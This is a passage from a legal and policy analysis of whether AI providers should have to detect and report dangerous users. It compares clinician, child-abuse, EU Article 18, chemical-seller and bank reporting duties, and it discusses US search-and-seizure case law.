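New York created a much broader duty after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Since March 2013, the state's SAFE Act has required mental health professionals to report any patient who, in their reasonable judgment, is likely to do serious harm to themselves or others. The duty applies even if the patient has made no threat and has no particular victim in mind.

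The report goes to a county health official. If the official agrees, the state receives the patient's name and checks whether the patient has a gun licence. The patient cannot get a handgun permit for five years and may lose an existing one. Monroe County's *NY SAFE Act* explains that the federal privacy rule allows clinicians to make these reports without the patient's consent because state law requires them.

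Between 16 March 2013 and 3 October 2014, professionals made 41,427 reports, about 500 a week. County officials passed on 40,678 of them, or 98%. *Update on NY SAFE Act and Keeping Guns* (2014), a post on a psychiatrists' blog, says the officials told The New York Times that they received so many names that they had become clerical workers "rubber-stamping the decisions". The law provided for human review of every case, but the officials had too little time to review them meaningfully.

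Very few of the people on the list had a gun permit to lose. When the list had 38,718 names, the state found 278 pistol permit holders on it, about one in 140, according to Fox News' *New York flags 278 gun owners as mentally unstable*, which cites the Syracuse Post-Standard. MDedge quotes earlier testimony that officials had acted on 11 of the first 6,000 reports.

The law may have achieved more than the 278 matches, because the list also stops people from getting a handgun permit later. NBC New York reported that a state official defended the total to the Times by noting that New York's psychiatric hospitals had admitted 144,000 people in 2012 alone. Some cases were plainly serious, such as those of two people who had tried to kill themselves with guns. However, people on the list could still buy a rifle or shotgun in most of the state, where no permit was required. New York did not count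 how many guns it had removed because of the reports, so nobody can say how many deaths the law prevented.

Fear of lawsuits does not fully explain why clinicians reported so many people, because the Act protects them whether or not they report, provided they decide "reasonably and in good faith", according to the text in Niagara County's *SAFE Act*. Local officials said staff felt compelled to routinely report mentally ill patients whom police or ambulances brought to an emergency room. The vague threshold probably contributed. A psychiatrist at a Queens hospital told the Times it could cover "anybody who expresses any kind of dangerousness". Clinicians may also have doubted that a court would find their silence reasonable after a shooting. Immunity for both choices may therefore not prevent defensive reporting if the threshold is vague and reporting takes little effort.

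The total reached 101,517 reports on 98,582 people by about 2019, according to the New York State Governor's Office. WNYC's *Advocates Warn Against New York Linking Gun Violence and Mental Illness* counts more than 85,000 people reported up to 2016. If both figures are right, reporting slowed sharply after 2016, though neither source mentions or explains a slowdown.

The SAFE Act also did little to protect people in immediate danger. A clinician's report started an administrative check on gun licences, but the Act did not let clinicians directly ask the police to take a patient's weapons. By contrast, officers went to find Poddar in August 1969 after Moore called the campus police.

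### Should everyone have to report, or only professionals?

Clinicians must also report suspected child abuse. Every state requires certain professionals, such as doctors, teachers and social workers, to do so. Eighteen states also require anyone else who suspects abuse to report it, according to *Injury Patterns and Demographics in Child and Adolescent Assault Victims*. Researchers can therefore compare these states with the others to see what happens when the duty extends to people without training.

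*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (2017) used national data on 204,414 children reported in 2013 as victims of physical abuse. Relative to their populations, states that required everyone to report suspected abuse did not have more reports or more confirmed reports than states that required only certain professionals to report it. The public made a larger share of the reports in states that required everyone to report. After adjustment for differences between cases, reports in those states were less likely to be confirmed, and the difference was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for reports from professionals.

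This evidence suggests that requiring everyone to report changed who reported but did not help investigators confirm more abuse. However, the study covers only one year, so it cannot show what happened when a state changed its law. States that required everyone to report may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) looked at all types of maltreatment in the 2019 fiscal year and found no overall relationship between a state's reporting rules and the share of investigated reports that investigators confirmed. The 2017 study had a somewhat different result, perhaps because it covered only physical abuse, but neither study found that a universal duty made reports more accurate overall.

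The type of harm seemed to matter more. Reports of neglect alone were less likely to be confirmed than other reports, even in states that required training for mandated reporters. Child Trends attributes this to the difficulty of distinguishing neglect from poverty. Training may be less useful than lawmakers hope when what must be reported is hard to define, and "dangerous conversation" is at least as hard to define as neglect.

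U.S. child welfare agencies receive about 4 million child maltreatment referrals a year. They accept about 2 million for an investigation or another response, and confirm about 600,000. An unconfirmed report may still be true, because the investigator may lack evidence. An investigation that finds nothing can still be intrusive. Caseworkers sometimes pressured families into letting them search closets and pantries without a court order, according to ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023).

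After the Penn State child sex abuse case, in which adults had failed to report serious abuse, Pennsylvania extended the duty to report to almost anyone in contact with children. In *Preventing Child Abuse*, Raz, a physician and historian, describes how the new reports overwhelmed Philadelphia's hotline, leading to long waits and unanswered calls, with no evidence that children were better off. Raz worries that this delays help for children in immediate danger. Surveys suggest that doctors who fail to report abuse often haven't recognised it, or don't trust the child welfare agency to respond well. A broader duty or a larger fine would not fix either problem.

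## Which duties already cover online threats and suspicious buyers?

In the European Union, AI providers may already have to report dangerous users. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, requires some companies to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether this covers chatbot conversations.

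Some users don't threaten anyone but ask an AI system for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The closest existing duties require companies that sell explosives ingredients or controlled drugs to report suspicious customers.

### What Article 18 requires

Article 18 applies to hosting services such as web hosts, cloud storage and social networks, which store information for their users. The duty begins when a host "becomes aware of any information giving rise to a suspicion" that a crime involving a threat to life or safety has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place. The host must then promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has.

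Article 18 sets a low threshold. The host only has to suspect a crime, which may still lie in the future and need not be imminent. American law lets companies choose whether to report planned offences to the CyberTipline. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had lived in Europe and Article 18 had applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not have closed the case just because it found no imminent planning. It would also have had to decide whether it suspected that an attack was likely.

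Under Article 8 of the DSA, hosts have no general obligation to monitor what users store or to look for signs of illegal activity.

The report goes to the member state concerned, which can be where the crime, the suspect or the victim is. A host that cannot identify that state with reasonable certainty must report to the authorities in the state where it is established, to Europol (the EU's police agency), or to both. OpenAI, which serves the EU through an Irish company, would then report to the Irish authorities, Europol or both.

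It is less clear which crimes count. The DSA's preamble gives only examples, drawn from EU laws on terrorism, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. The European Commission consulted companies and authorities on the problem between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026). In its questionnaire, which appears in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026), the Commission concedes that Article 18 "remains open for interpretation in certain areas".

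BSA, a trade group for software companies, replied that hosts would need to know the criminal law of all 27 member states. It also asked how much a company must know before it has a "suspicion", and whether the duty covers harm that happened months ago. It warned that without clearer answers, companies may report too much. BSA's members would benefit from a narrower duty, but the German government, which receives the reports, also calls Article 18 very vague.

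### What hosts have reported in Germany

Companies' transparency reports contain little information about how often they use Article 18. The DSA does not require hosts to include the number of Article 18 notices in their annual reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes government orders, complaints about illegal content and the company's own moderation, but does not mention Article 18.

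Germany has better data, because its government must report to parliament every year on the notices that reach the federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA). The government's first report, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*, covers October 2023 to December 2024. In that time the BKA received 1,789 notices that it could identify as Article 18 notices, all but 16 of them in 2024.

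The BKA also received a much larger number of reports about child sexual abuse through NCMEC, the American clearinghouse. The government counts these as Article 18 notices too, but leaves them out of its detailed analysis because American law already required them and Article 18 had not visibly changed how companies reported. The table shows both routes for 2024. A "very large" service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

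| Route to the BKA in 2024 | Very large services | Smaller services |
|---|---|---|
| Direct notices under Article 18 | 82 | 1,691 |
| Reports through NCMEC | 127,359 | 80,094 |

Three companies, the chat services Knuddels and Deutscher Chat and the web host Hetzner, sent 87% of the direct notices over the whole period. The government suspects that the largest platforms are not fully complying. That may be true, but the count could also miss some of their notices, because companies can send them to other German authorities and the BKA cannot count those that arrive without a label.

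Few of the direct notices concerned violence. Of the 1,253 that pointed to a crime, 1,055 concerned sexual offences and ten concerned killing or bodily injury. Another 62 concerned offences against personal freedom, a category of German law that includes threats and stalking. OpenAI does not appear among the companies that sent direct notices. The German figures are therefore weak evidence of how Article 18 would work when people describe violence to a chatbot.

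The BKA's difficulties with the notices would probably recur, though, because American officers have similar difficulties with CyberTipline reports. In 2024 the BKA found 29% of the direct notices irrelevant to police work, and it could identify the responsible local force in only 64% of cases. The government blames the second problem largely on missing information and differences in how companies write their notices.

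The BKA now has an online portal where companies can enter the user's details, the relevant files and an explanation of the context. They must also mark whether the notice is a "threat case", in which someone's life or safety is at risk and harm is reasonably probable in the foreseeable future. The portal does not handle emergencies, so the BKA tells companies to dial 110, the German police number, in those cases. A reviewer in Dublin or San Francisco would need another way to reach German police with an urgent warning.

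Hosts also reported 18 suicide announcements. Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so Article 18 does not require these reports, but the BKA handles them as part of its work to prevent danger.

### Does a chatbot host its users' conversations?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT fits this definition. They reason that users provide the prompts and implicitly ask ChatGPT to store them, because users expect to return to old conversations and the service needs earlier messages to give coherent answers. They note that the DSA's preamble mentions a "direct request" for spreading information to the public but not for storing it, so an indirect request may be enough.

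Custom GPTs are an easier case. These are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files and can share. Someone who creates one plainly wants OpenAI to keep it.

Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI falls outside the definition because the model, not the user, produces the text. They cited a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that a host can lose its status by taking an active role in the content. The argument is a good one for ChatGPT's answers, but an Article 18 report would mostly concern what the user typed. The ruling also dealt with when a host loses its protection from liability, so it may not free a company from a host's duties.

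A more serious objection is that a ChatGPT user wants an answer, and storage is only a by-product. The objection seems strongest for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user chose not to save them. If the duty depends on the user's implied wish to keep the conversation, someone planning an attack might take their messages outside Article 18 by changing a setting. For ordinary saved conversations, Lorente and Gardhouse probably have the better argument, but no court appears to have tested it.

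The Commission apparently has not taken a public position on this question. Before it decided how to classify ChatGPT, a spokesperson said only that language models could fall under the DSA "case by case", according to PYMNTS. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, mentions neither hosting nor Article 18.

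The designation does not settle the matter indirectly either, because the DSA does not specify whether search engines are hosts. Lorente and Gardhouse think they are. EU governments proposed giving search engines the same liability protection as caching services, which store data only briefly to speed up delivery and have no duty under Article 18. The final law did not adopt that proposal or assign search engines to any category.

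It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users there. Many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

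From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security and people's physical well-being. Regulators could use this duty to question how OpenAI decides which users to report. However, the duty concerns risks across the whole service and does not itself require OpenAI to tell the police about a particular person.

OpenAI may consider itself a hosting service under the DSA for at least some purposes. Its 2025 transparency report covers ChatGPT and includes notices under Article 16, which applies only to hosting services. However, the report also covers a public catalogue of custom GPTs and a developer forum, and either could be the reason OpenAI reports these notices.

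### A narrower duty for terrorism and a wider one for hate

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, a host that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the authorities that investigate crime in the member state concerned. If it cannot identify that state, it must notify a contact point in its home country and send the information to Europol.

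This duty would rarely apply to a chatbot, because the regulation covers hosts only insofar as they spread information to the public, and most chatbot conversations are private. If someone wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT and posted it on a social network, the regulation could apply, but the social network would usually have to report it. The two EU duties can overlap. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* notes that a DSA report to the BKA can turn into a case under the terrorism regulation, and EUmonitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* lists the regulation among the EU laws that the DSA leaves in place.

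Germany tried a much broader duty, which applied even when nobody's life was in danger. From February 2022, Section 3a of its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to report posts to the federal criminal police (BKA) if they had removed the posts after a complaint and the posts showed concrete signs of a listed crime, such as inciting hatred, threatening someone or displaying banned symbols. The networks also had to send data that could help identify the author. According to the German government's *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen* (2025), the BKA expected about 250,000 reports a year, and on the day the duty began it opened a central office, the ZMI, to process them.

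The expected reports never came, because the big platforms challenged the duty in court. In March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne sided with Google and Meta in urgent proceedings. EU law generally lets an online company follow the rules of the member state where it is based. Both companies were based in Ireland, so the court held that Germany could not impose section 3a on them. The ruling was about which country may regulate a company, so it did not settle whether mass reporting of hate posts was a good idea.

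Germany replaced most of NetzDG with a law to accompany the DSA, fully in force since May 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Anwendung und Umsetzung des Digital Services Act* (2024). Platforms now have only the narrower duty in Article 18. The ZMI still exists, but 6,073 of the 6,241 reports it received in the second quarter of 2025 came from "trusted flaggers", such as the anti-hate hotline Hessen gegen Hetze, rather than platforms, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"*. Even with these, the office received reports at about a tenth of the rate the BKA had once expected.

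The same legal obstacle could arise for AI companies. OpenAI's EU business is based in Ireland, so a German or French law requiring it to report dangerous users might fail. A clearer duty would probably have to come from the EU, either through guidance on Article 18 or through an amendment.

### How sellers report suspicious buyers

Article 18 requires a suspicion that somebody has committed or will commit a crime. Sellers of some dangerous products often have much less evidence. They see a customer who wants something with legitimate uses, and they must decide whether the purchase makes sense.

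EU Regulation 2019/1148 covers chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a transaction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. The regulation lists behaviour they should consider, such as failing to give a plausible reason for the purchase, refusing to show identification or insisting on an unusual form of payment.

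A seller has 24 hours to report after deciding that a transaction is suspicious, and may refuse the sale. A seller who refuses must still report, because the duty also covers attempted purchases. The report should identify the customer if possible, and goes to a national contact point that must be available day and night. Sellers must also have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, so ignorance is not a complete defence. In this respect they resemble banks more than hosting services.

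American drug distributors have a similar duty under the Controlled Substances Act and Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rules. They must run a system for spotting suspicious orders of controlled drugs and report those orders to the DEA when they discover them. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large, unusually frequent or far from a customer's normal pattern. The customers are mostly pharmacies, hospitals and other businesses, so a distributor can compare each order with that customer's past orders and with those of similar customers.

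The drug rules also show that a reporting duty can produce too few reports. In 2017 McKesson, one of the largest American distributors, agreed to pay $150 million over allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders. The Justice Department said that in Colorado the company had processed more than 1.6 million orders over about five years and reported 16 as suspicious. A distributor earns money from each order and risks losing a customer by reporting one. AI providers with large business customers could have the same incentive not to report.

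### Could AI providers do the same?

An AI provider that catches someone trying to develop a weapon is in a position somewhat like the chemical seller's. The user may not have threatened anyone, named a victim or set a date, so a duty designed for violent threats could fail to cover them. The precursor rules avoid this problem because suspicion about the purpose of a purchase is enough to trigger the duty to report.

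However, the precursor rules depend on a short official list of substances, so a seller knows when a customer has asked for one. Dangerous information is harder to define, because students, doctors and security researchers all have reasons to ask questions that would worry a reviewer in another context, and many of the answers are in textbooks. A duty to report everyone who asked about a dangerous subject would produce mostly false reports. It would be more workable to require a report only after a trained reviewer had found that a user made a sustained attempt to get help the provider prohibits and had no plausible legitimate reason.

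AI providers can adopt another part of the sellers' system without any new law. A seller who is unsure about a customer can ask what the product is for and check the answer. An AI provider could ask users to show that they work for a laboratory or a security company before helping with the most sensitive tasks. This would not expose every liar, but it would give reviewers better evidence than the wording of a prompt.

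Cyberattacks are different because an AI system may carry out part of the attack itself. The provider's records can then show what the user did, so reviewers have less need to guess the user's intent. The records may also identify the targets, so the provider could warn them directly, much as a clinician may warn a patient's intended victim. Reports about weapons development would need to reach specialists, since few local police officers could judge whether a scientific conversation was dangerous. The national contact points in the precursor rules offer a model here too.

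American privacy law could prevent AI companies from reporting some dangerous users. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception may not apply to someone who has spent months trying to acquire a dangerous capability, because the danger may not be urgent enough. The company might then have to rely on another exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of its own rights and property.

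### De Mello Barreto's proposal for catastrophic misuse

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, considers what a duty for such cases might look like. It focuses on bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, because government-mandated monitoring is easier to justify for catastrophes than for ordinary crime. A provider can ban a malicious user, but the user can move to a competitor or spread the work across several models so that no single company sees the pattern. De Mello Barreto therefore wants a central reporting system that can alert other developers.

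One of the two American models the analysis compares is the CyberTipline, which courts have accepted largely because it does not require companies to look for abuse material. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report without a duty to look might encourage AI providers to look less. They could also move to AI models that run on the user's device, or to encryption that lets a model process data the company cannot read.

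The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records as well as file reports. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. De Mello Barreto finds three reasons in the decision: the government needed legal process to get the records, the requirements covered particular kinds of transaction, and the records were clearly connected to law enforcement. An AI law could similarly require providers to keep records of specific high-risk behaviour.

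Conversations with a chatbot are much more intimate than bank records, though. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to records of where a person's phone had been, even though a phone company held them. De Mello Barreto takes three questions from that case: how revealing the information is, how much of it there is, and whether people can avoid creating it. AI conversations are already very revealing, and their volume is growing. The case for protection is weakest on the third question because people choose what to type, but it will become stronger if AI becomes hard to avoid at work.

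De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards that go beyond those for banks:

- Software would scan only for indicators of catastrophic misuse that the rules had defined in advance.
- Providers could not send the government conversations in bulk if nothing in them had raised a flag.
- Providers would delete the collected data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it.
- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it revealed another crime.
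- An independent board would check that monitoring did not expand, and users could sue if someone misused their data.

The restriction on police use is the most valuable of these and probably the hardest to keep. It would let a provider report a suspected bioweapons project without exposing the user to prosecution for drug use mentioned in the same chat. But officers who came across evidence of a serious crime would face strong pressure to act on it, and legislators would face pressure to let them.

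The analysis is also less specific about reporting than about privacy. It sets no threshold for when a provider must report a user, and does not specify who would judge whether a scientific request was sinister. Its examples include SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours. That bill mostly covered failures of AI systems and their safeguards, so it is a better precedent for incident reports than for reports about users.

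### What providers share voluntarily

For now, AI providers decide for themselves what to tell governments about this kind of misuse. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had found what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the hacking and propaganda operations it has disrupted. In 2025 it also said it might notify law enforcement in egregious cases of biological misuse.

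Anthropic's published policy is broad enough to cover both weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's requires an imminent risk before a user is referred to the police, so it might not cover someone who quietly seeks a dangerous capability.

Voluntary sharing probably works best for large state-backed hacking campaigns. Exposing them gives the provider a reputation for vigilance, and the victims clearly benefit from hearing about them. Reporting a lone user who repeatedly seeks help with a weapon brings the company no such publicity, and if it banned the account and told nobody, the public would not normally find out.

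## Must an AI company search for dangerous users?

A law could require AI companies to report dangerous users they know about without requiring them to search for such users. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages in June 2025 only because it had chosen to scan ChatGPT conversations. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to decide whether this user met the threshold for reporting. A competitor that didn't scan conversations would not have faced that decision, because it would not have known about the messages.

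American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to search for it. Under section 2258A(f) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2022), a provider does not have to monitor its users or their communications, or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. The subsection is headed "Protection of privacy", but it also protects prosecutions, because courts might exclude evidence from a search the government had ordered.

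### Why Congress avoids ordering searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict private companies, so a company that searches its users' files on its own initiative can give the results to the police, even if the search was intrusive. But if the company acts as the government's agent, the Amendment applies and the company will usually need a warrant.

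The leading case on when a private company becomes a government agent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. The government conceded that the railways were its agents in the required tests but denied it for the optional ones. The Supreme Court held that they were its agents in the optional tests too, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them. So if Congress presses companies to carry out a search, calling it voluntary may not prevent them from becoming government agents.

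The Court then upheld the railway tests, though they were done without warrants, partly because their purpose was to prevent accidents and not to prosecute staff. So a law that made AI companies search for dangerous users would not automatically be unconstitutional. But its reports would go to the police, and Darren Zhou's case shows that such reports can lead to felony charges. The law would be more like the one in *Skinner* if police could use the reports only to prevent harm, as De Mello Barreto proposes for catastrophic misuse.

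Defendants have often argued that the CyberTipline law turns online services into government agents. According to *Digital Dog Sniffers* (Park, 2025), every federal appeals court to decide the question has rejected this argument because the law does not require companies to search. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, wrote in 2022, "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

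The wording of the statute matters, but so do a company's dealings with the police. Kosseff's *Online Service Providers and the Fight Against Child Exploitation* warns that a court might treat a platform as a government agent if it works too closely with law enforcement. This is awkward for AI companies because the police could help them detect dangerous users. A general briefing on the warning signs before past attacks is probably safe, but asking a company to watch a particular user is much closer to ordering a search.

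### What the police may read without a warrant

If a private company searches something on its own initiative, the police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. Two cases about abuse images show why it matters who opened the file first.

In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software stopped an email because one of its four images matched a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. The court held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, even though it is a private nonprofit. Congress had given NCMEC law enforcement powers that no private citizen has, and up to 75% of its budget came from the federal government. The court also held that the analyst had searched further than AOL's software had.

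No other federal appeals court has ruled directly on NCMEC's status, but a clearinghouse that Congress set up for violent threats could easily meet the same description.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police had needed a warrant to look at images that nobody else had opened. Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with pictures that its staff had previously classified as abuse. Google reported the attachments automatically, and NCMEC forwarded them unopened to a task force in San Diego. An officer looked at them without a warrant, then used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court vacated Wilson's conviction, for which he had received an 11-year sentence.

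Other courts disagree. A California state court had approved the same search of the four images, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits allow police to open files that match known abuse images. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth, but added that a match may well be enough evidence to get a warrant.

A flag from software that looks for threats is weaker evidence than a match. In *Wilson*, a Google employee had at least seen what was apparently the same picture. When software flags a new conversation, no person has judged it, and the software may be wrong about what it means. If the Constitution protects chatbot conversations, the reasoning in *Wilson* suggests that police would need a warrant or an emergency to read one that the company's staff hadn't read. Human review would avoid the delay of getting a warrant, as long as the company sent only what its reviewer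 had read.

### Could Congress treat chatbots like banks?

Banks do have to look for suspicious activity, and the Fourth Amendment is little obstacle because of *United States v. Miller* (1976). The Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank. It reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on to the government. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

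If the third-party doctrine covered everything people give to technology companies, the Constitution would allow the government to demand almost anyone's chatbot history without a warrant. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter*, the phone-location case. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person's life than bank records do, and that people don't really choose to share them, because modern life requires a phone and phones create the records automatically.

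The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained location data from Google, including about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search, despite the government's argument that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the feature that recorded it. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also held that using an ordinary phone service is not "sharing" information in the normal sense of wanting somebody else to see it.

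In May, before that decision, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found that no federal court appeared to have decided whether chatbot histories have constitutional protection. Courts could reasonably apply *Miller* to them, because a ChatGPT user wants OpenAI's system to process the message and answer it, while an email provider only carries a message to somebody else. OpenAI has also announced that its staff may review flagged conversations. In *Ackerman*, the Tenth Circuit suggested that a user's claim to privacy might depend on how regularly the company accessed emails and whether users knew. If so, companies that openly monitor conversations could weaken their users' constitutional protection.

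*Chatrie* makes that outcome less likely. A chatbot history can reveal at least as much about a user as a record of where they have been, including things they have told nobody else. Users who want an answer from software also may not want an employee to read the question. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that speakers on a legal panel took this view before the ruling, based on *Carpenter*. Courts will probably protect chatbot conversations, and if they do, Congress could not simply copy the monitoring duty it imposes on banks.

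The government might have more freedom to require hash matching. Park explains that some scholars compare hash matching to a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court does not treat a dog's sniff as a search, because the sniff reveals only whether contraband is present. That argument does not apply to scanning for violent threats, because the software would have to interpret millions of lawful conversations to find a few dangerous ones.

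Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a government statement on the online safety bill, lists this protection among the rights the bill engages. A law authorising a search must appropriately balance privacy against the state's aim and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. A duty to scan every conversation for the police could be hard to defend on that test if it exposed many harmless people for each dangerous one it found.

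The bill does not appear to go that far. It would require crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026). To follow such a protocol, a company would need some way to notice a crisis, but it could respond to the user without telling the police.

### How a company could avoid knowing

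Like De Mello Barreto, Lior worries in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that AI companies would monitor less if they had to report only users they knew were dangerous. Without switching monitoring off, they could make the software less sensitive, hire fewer reviewers or delete conversations sooner, and outsiders would probably not notice.

An AI company could put chat histories out of its own reach, as Google did with location data. Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene in 2016, and more than 11,000 such warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data from its servers to users' devices, and it now says it cannot answer these warrants, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie*. The change also protects the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, so it would be hard for a law to forbid it.

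Child-protection reporting gives mixed evidence on how strongly companies are tempted not to search. Krishna (2021) complains in *Internet.gov* that technology companies do little to find abuse material because the law requires so little of them. Yet many companies search voluntarily, evidently for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation. The temptation might be stronger for violent threats, because a flagged account can become the main evidence in a lawsuit after an attack.

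One possible answer is a rule against wilful blindness, which would treat a company as knowing something if it deliberately avoided finding out. The Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would have made online services report certain drug crimes to the Drug Enforcement Administration, included such a rule. It did not require companies to search, but it did not let them "deliberately blind" themselves to readily apparent violations. The bill expired in January 2025.

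A rule like this would cover a manager who told reviewers not to open the most alarming flags. It would do much less about a company that had never built a detection system, because no particular user would have appeared dangerous to it. Because "blindness" is vague, Park thinks cautious companies would have scanned and reported more than necessary to avoid penalties, though courts would probably still have regarded them as private parties. Privacy groups feared that prosecutors would treat encryption as blindness, and the House version of the bill added a clause to protect encryption.

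A stronger rule would require a reasonable detection process, as the law does for banks and for European sellers of explosives ingredients. In the United States, this would be an order to search, which would raise constitutional problems. Putting the duties to detect and to report in separate laws might not avoid them. Connecticut already requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of imminent violence, but the response goes to the user. If the state also required companies to report what they detected, a defendant could argue that the two duties together amounted to a compelled search for the police.

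Audits would put some pressure on companies to search for dangerous users without legally requiring it. An auditor could send a chatbot invented conversations, some dangerous and some harmless, and measure how many the software flagged and how long reviewers took to read them. The auditor could repeat the test every year and publish the results to show whether a company was searching less, without reading any real user's messages. Companies might learn to do well on the test conversations and still miss real ones, so the auditor would have to keep changing them. If the law set a minimum score, it would in effect impose a duty to detect dangerous users.

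Under American law, the safest combination is probably a duty based on actual knowledge, a narrow rule against wilful blindness, and public audits. A company could still choose not to search for dangerous users, but the audits would make that choice public.

### When does a company know what its software has flagged?

Companies can make child-protection reports based on software alone. Google reported Wilson's images without anyone opening them, and the officer's affidavit described Google as having become "aware" of them. Relying on software alone is reasonable when it matches a picture that a person has already classified, but less so when it estimates that a new conversation might be dangerous.

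A law also cannot treat a company as knowing everything its AI system processes. ChatGPT processes every message to answer it, so OpenAI would count as knowing the contents of every conversation.

Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes that companies send whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to tell the police. Companies then could not avoid the duty by leaving flags unread. But if the tipline counted as part of the government, as NCMEC did in *Ackerman*, its experts might need a warrant to read a conversation that no one at the company had read.

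Lior would apply the duty only after software has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. This rule fits the search cases better, because a person at the company has read the messages before the police do. But a company could delay the duty by employing too few reviewers. OpenAI's review team reportedly already has a backlog.

The law might workably define a company as knowing about messages once a reviewer, employed or contracted, has read them. If the company doesn't read its most urgent flagged messages by a fixed deadline, the law could treat it as knowing about those too. The deadline carries some constitutional risk, because it would press staff to read conversations they might otherwise have left alone. But it demands less than scanning everybody, since it applies only to what the company has already chosen to flag.

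The law's knowledge requirement should be met when the company knows what a user's messages say, even if it doesn't know that the user is dangerous. Otherwise a reviewer could read a detailed plan and avoid the duty to report by doubting that the user meant it. The reporting threshold should determine whether the messages are alarming enough to report.

Lawmakers could also require companies to state whether a person or software found the evidence, as the Cooper Davis Act would have done. The police would then know how much weight to give a report and whether they might need a warrant to read the attached messages.

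### Which companies and systems would the duty cover?

The CyberTipline law covers only services offered to the public, so an employer's in-house chatbot might fall outside it. A new law could name AI providers directly to avoid arguments over whether chatbots fit the older law's categories. It would still have to deal with the different ways people use AI models.

| How people use the model | Who can read the conversation | Problem for a reporting duty |
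|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own chatbot | The developer | Account details may not show who the user is |
| Through another company's app | The app company and often the developer | The developer may see a threat but not know whose it is |
| Through a service that keeps no data | Software, briefly | Reviewers have nothing to read later |
| Through a service that encrypts conversations so that staff cannot read them | Only the user | The company cannot learn of a threat |
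| On the user's own computer | Only the user | No company is running the system |

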